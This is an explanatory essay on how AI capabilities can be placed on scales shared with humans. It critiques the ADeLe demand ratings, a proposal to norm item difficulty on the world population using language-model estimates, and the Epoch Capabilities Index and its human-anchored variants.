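Even a carefully documented sample of sixty nurses shows only how an AI compares with those nurses. Romero and colleagues propose using the world's population instead of a chosen group. They would express an item's difficulty as the share of people who could answer it correctly and report an AI's abilities on the same scale, so schoolchildren, nurses and AI systems would each have a position on it.

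### Rating what each item demands

The proposal builds on ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. ADeLe rates each item on 18 dimensions. Eleven are mental abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are kinds of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the item is and its "volume", which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to finish it. METR uses that time directly as its scale, mainly for software tasks.

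A guide for each dimension defines levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three sample items per level. For example, a question about a false-belief story may be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks this way. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the items, then met to settle their larger disagreements. Agreement among the five averaged 0.83 before the meeting, and agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. All five were co-authors of the study, so people relying only on the written guides might agree less.

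A model's ability on a dimension is the difficulty level at which it gets half of the items right, counting only items that are no more demanding on any other dimension. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant items correctly. If the testers had included many more of the hardest items, its accuracy would have dropped below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because ability depends on how often the model succeeds at each level, not on how many items each level contains.

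Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict which items a model would get right. Given one item that the model answered correctly and one that it missed, their predictor gave the correct one a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for unfamiliar tasks and 75% for entirely unfamiliar benchmarks. This is good evidence that the ratings capture what is hard for language models, but all 15 test-takers were models, so it isn't evidence about people.

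Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb to link the levels to people. For knowledge, they thought of levels 1 to 5 as roughly elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They looked at how many people reach each stage and extended the pattern to the other dimensions. Under the resulting rule, an item is at level 2 if a random group of 100 people has a 95% chance of including someone who can solve it. If p is the share of people who can solve it, then (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p is about 3%. At level 3, the group has 1,000 people and p is about 0.3%.

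### From a level to a share of humanity

Romero and colleagues, who include several of ADeLe's creators, tried to replace this rule with estimates based on human results. They began with text-only items from five tests that people had already taken.

| Test | Who took it | Items used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS | Pupils in grades 4 and 8 in dozens of countries | 300 |
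| ICAR | About 240,000 people, with an average age in the mid-twenties | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults, recruited at ages 40 to 69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 American and British residents aged 19 to 78 | 401 |

A language model rated each item's demands with ADeLe's guides. Language models then estimated the share of the world's people who would get it right. One PISA question gives a formula linking the length of a man's steps to the number he takes per minute, and pupils must work out how fast he walks if each step is 0.80 metres. Only 19% solved it. Romero and colleagues gave the models this figure and a description of the pupils, and asked for the chance that a person chosen at random from the world's population in 2025 would succeed. They told the models to allow for differences in age, schooling and health, and for what people forget after they leave school. They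 put such questions to five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1, in 27 wordings.

The next step turns shares into levels. In ADeLe's original scheme, the share of people who succeed at level L is

p(L) = √B × B^(−L)

The base B is the factor by which the share falls with each level. With B = 10, level 2 corresponds to 3.162 × 0.01, or about 3.2% of people, which is close to the 3% from the rule of thumb. (Romero and colleagues also use a version without √B, in which level 2 would mean 1%.)

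If a level meant the same thing on every dimension, the base B would always be 10. Romero and colleagues tested this by taking, for each dimension, the items on which it was the highest demand or tied for highest. They averaged the estimated difficulty of these items at each level and fitted a straight line through the averages. The slope gave a base of about 5.1 for knowledge and 32 for volume. With these bases, the formula implies that 8.7% of people can do a level 2 task for knowledge, but only 0.55% can do one for volume.

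That sixteen-fold gap is misleading, because a line has a starting height as well as a slope. The appendix gives both:

log₁₀(√10 / p) = slope × L + starting height

For knowledge, the slope is 0.71 and the starting height is 0.80. At level 2, the right-hand side is 2.22, which makes p about 1.9%. For volume, the slope is 1.50 and the starting height is −0.55, which makes p about 1.1% at the same level.

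| Dimension | Base | Level 2 from the base alone | Level 2 from the whole line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, in the original scheme | 10 | 3.2% | – |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 8.7% | 1.9% |
| Volume | 32 | 0.55% | 1.1% |

The base measures how quickly tasks get harder from one level to the next, but not how hard any level is. For example, at Llama's level of 4.3 in natural science, about one person in 6,300 would succeed under the original scheme, one in 500 if we change only the base, and one in 2,300 if we use the whole line.

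None of these figures is the share of people who could match the model. Suppose a test has 1,000 obscure facts, and a different 0.1% of people know each one. Every item then has a success rate of 0.1%, and the average person knows one fact. A model that knows 500 of the facts has an ability at exactly that 0.1% level. Nobody comes close to its score, even though the level sounds like that of the best person in 1,000. The scale can therefore greatly understate a model's lead over any individual on knowledge.

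On several dimensions, the levels hardly correspond to difficulty for people. The base was 1.7 for quantitative reasoning, 1.6 for comprehension and 1.26 for spatial reasoning. With a base of 1.26, the share of people who succeed falls by a factor of 2.5 between level 1 and level 5, compared with 10,000 in the original scheme. For understanding other minds, the slope was negative, so people found items with higher ratings easier.

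Romero and colleagues blame the negative slope on having too few such items at levels 3 and 4. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, they suggest moving some existing levels down and writing harder items for the top. This seems reasonable, since tests for schoolchildren and the general public contain few very hard questions. But the ratings might be a poor guide to what people find hard, or the estimated success rates might be wrong. For now, a model that reaches level 4 in spatial reasoning has not clearly outperformed more people than one at level 2.

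### Can a language model guess how the world would do?

Nobody has given these items to a random sample of humanity, so the world success rates are unchecked estimates. Romero and colleagues tested the method on an easier problem with known answers. They told a model how one subgroup, such as the women or the pupils from one country, had done on an item, and asked it how the full sample had done.

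Their appendix also shows how well a tester would do without a model if they assumed that the full sample performed exactly as well as the subgroup.

| Test | Average error, five models | Average error, no adjustment | Correlation, five models | Correlation, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.83 |

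On ICAR, a set of short reasoning puzzles, the models cut the error by 37 to 56%. On TIMSS, a mathematics and science test, the adjustment mostly made the estimates worse. All five models' estimates correlated less with the true results than the unadjusted figures did. Only two models reduced the average error, both by less than one percentage point. The comparison is approximate because the unadjusted figures are averages over separate countries, while the models' figures appear to pool all their predictions. Still, a tester who wanted to know which TIMSS questions were hardest would probably have done better to use the subgroup's unadjusted results.

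Estimating the world's success rate is much more like the TIMSS problem than the ICAR one, because it involves extending results across countries and school systems, and from pupils to pensioners and people who never went to school. Most people in the larger ICAR studies were young, and in one of them about three-quarters lived in the United States. Romero and colleagues argue that the ICAR results show what models can do in principle, and that better models and training data may close the gap. They may be right, and models have improved a lot since the ones they used. However, a better model would still have little data on groups that researchers have rarely tested.

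The error figures also make the method look more accurate than it is for items that few people can solve, which make up all of the scale's upper levels. The errors are in percentage points, but the levels depend on ratios. With a base of 10, if the true success rate is 50% and the model estimates 53%, the item's level is off by only 0.03. If the true rate is 1% and the model estimates 4%, the error is still 3 points, but the level is off by 0.6.

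The models' estimates for the world population also differed. On TIMSS, DeepSeek V3.1's estimates were off from the pupils' actual results by 9 points on average, while those of the other four models were off by 43 to 45 points, so DeepSeek's estimates must have differed from each of the others' by at least 34 points on average. On ICAR, the estimates from DeepSeek and xAI's Grok 3 were at least 17 points apart. The world norm is not yet a fixed reference point because it depends this much on the choice of model.

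Testing real people would help at the lower levels. In the original scheme, a random sample of 1,000 people should include about 32 who can solve a given level 2 item, enough for a usable estimate. At level 5, even a sample of 100,000 would include only about three.

### Culture, infants and circularity

A language model learns from text that represents some societies much better than others. Romero and colleagues sorted the TIMSS countries by how well the method worked and found two groups. The correlation between estimated and true results was about 0.59 in the group that included the United States, England, Australia and Ireland. It was about 0.02 in the group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, so the estimates there were almost useless for ordering the questions by difficulty.

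Romero and colleagues reply that the method gets predictably worse with a country's cultural distance from the models' training data, and that testers could correct for this. But they formed the groups from the models' results and offered the cultural explanation afterwards. Finland fits that explanation poorly, and they suggest that the models misjudged when pupils in such countries learn each topic. A stronger test would measure cultural distance independently and then predict where the method fails. Even if the explanation is right, a world norm depends mainly on the places where the estimates are least reliable, because most people live outside the English-speaking countries.

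The dimensions themselves may also favour some cultures. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of the ADeLe study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that every list of abilities is "culture-laden", partly because it has to make sense to the people who use it.

A population that includes everyone also includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues accept that this may make "human level" easier for AI to reach than a baseline of healthy, educated people would. If a quarter of the world's people were too young or too ill to solve any of the items, an AI could outperform half of humanity by outperforming a third of the rest.

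They answer that the world population only fixes the units, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for the Celsius scale. In the example, leaving out the people who can't take the test would raise every success rate by a third and lower every level by about 0.12, without changing how the items or systems rank. Testers could also place any group on the scale. The 15-year-olds in PISA might be above the world average in monitoring their own thinking and below it in everyday knowledge. A tester who prefers the baseline that Burnell and colleagues propose, adults with a secondary education, could report those adults' level next to the AI's.

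This is a good defence of the units, but someone still has to choose which group of people to use and then test that group.

Romero and colleagues also consider the objection that it is circular to define a scale by human performance and then use it to measure humans. They compare this to using the average length of a human foot as a unit for measuring feet and everything else. The analogy answers the objection, because a person's foot can still be longer or shorter than the average. But finding that average requires measuring many feet, whereas here language models estimated the average, and a language model also rated the items. If these models make the same error in estimating what people find hard, measuring other language models on the scale won't reveal it.

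### Scales normed on AI models

A tester can avoid estimating anything about people by comparing models only with each other. The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on one scale in the spirit of item response theory. The current formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

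expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI uses models' benchmark scores to jointly estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. The slope is how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's number is relative to those two. The ARC-AGI puzzles, for example, have a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 140 should score about 25% on them and a model at 150 about 72%.

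Epoch AI's index is far cheaper to maintain than a scale based on people. Like other scales based on item response theory, it can compare models that took different tests. It also has no maximum. A scale based on the logarithm of the share of people who succeed can't place a problem that nobody alive can solve, because the share is zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Epoch AI's index can still place such a problem if some models solve it and others don't.

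According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the index's absolute values are "meaningless by themselves". A score of 150 doesn't indicate how many people a model outperforms or which jobs it can do. However, Epoch AI found that when the index was launched, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, which links the scores indirectly to human working time.

The ADeLe Team criticises the index for depending on which models and benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI says that a model's number may shift slightly when new results arrive, even if the model hasn't changed. Such small shifts do little harm. A bigger problem is that the statistics can detect only abilities on which models differ. If every model can spell, a spelling test doesn't separate them, so the analysis misses spelling even though some people find it hard. The ADeLe Team suggests that this partly explains why one study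 of language models found three underlying abilities, another two and a third only one. Human populations change too, but slowly enough for psychologists to get more consistent results.

The ADeLe Team also objects that one number can't explain why a model succeeds at one task and fails at another. A profile of 18 abilities is more useful for that, but a single number may be enough for tracking how fast AI is improving overall.

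### Adding people to Epoch's scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to combine the two approaches. Its paper *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added human baselines to the index because the scores "lack a real-world anchor". This exposed a problem that comparisons among models had partly hidden. Most people get nearly everything right on some abstract puzzles and do little better than chance on PhD-level science questions. Because many models show the opposite pattern, no single ordering of people and models can fit the results on both kinds of test.

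The group's next version, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), therefore scores each test-taker on four abilities, which it calls fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks) and "legacy QA" (older question-and-answer tests). It includes nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts.

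At the end of August 2026, the leading models were above all nine human groups on science. The index's creators think this mostly reflects breadth of recall, since every model since 2023 is above the human groups on that axis. On agentic tasks, the best models had roughly reached the "skilled generalist" level. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed average people but not experts. The fluid intelligence result is probably already out of date, because GPT-6 Astra came out in September and solved ARC-AGI-3's games in fewer moves than the median successful player on most levels.

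The human positions are also less certain than they look on a chart. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the typical test-taker had about six scores. Non-specialists had mostly taken the easy tests and experts the hard ones, so the scores alone could not determine how the groups compared. The index's creators had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on all four abilities. Even then, four of their ten runs produced a different solution, which fit the scores equally well but in which the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence.

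Researchers could settle which one is right with more testing, but not with more computing. If a few hundred people, from novices to specialists, took both the puzzles and the science questions, researchers could measure how the groups compare on each ability instead of assuming it.
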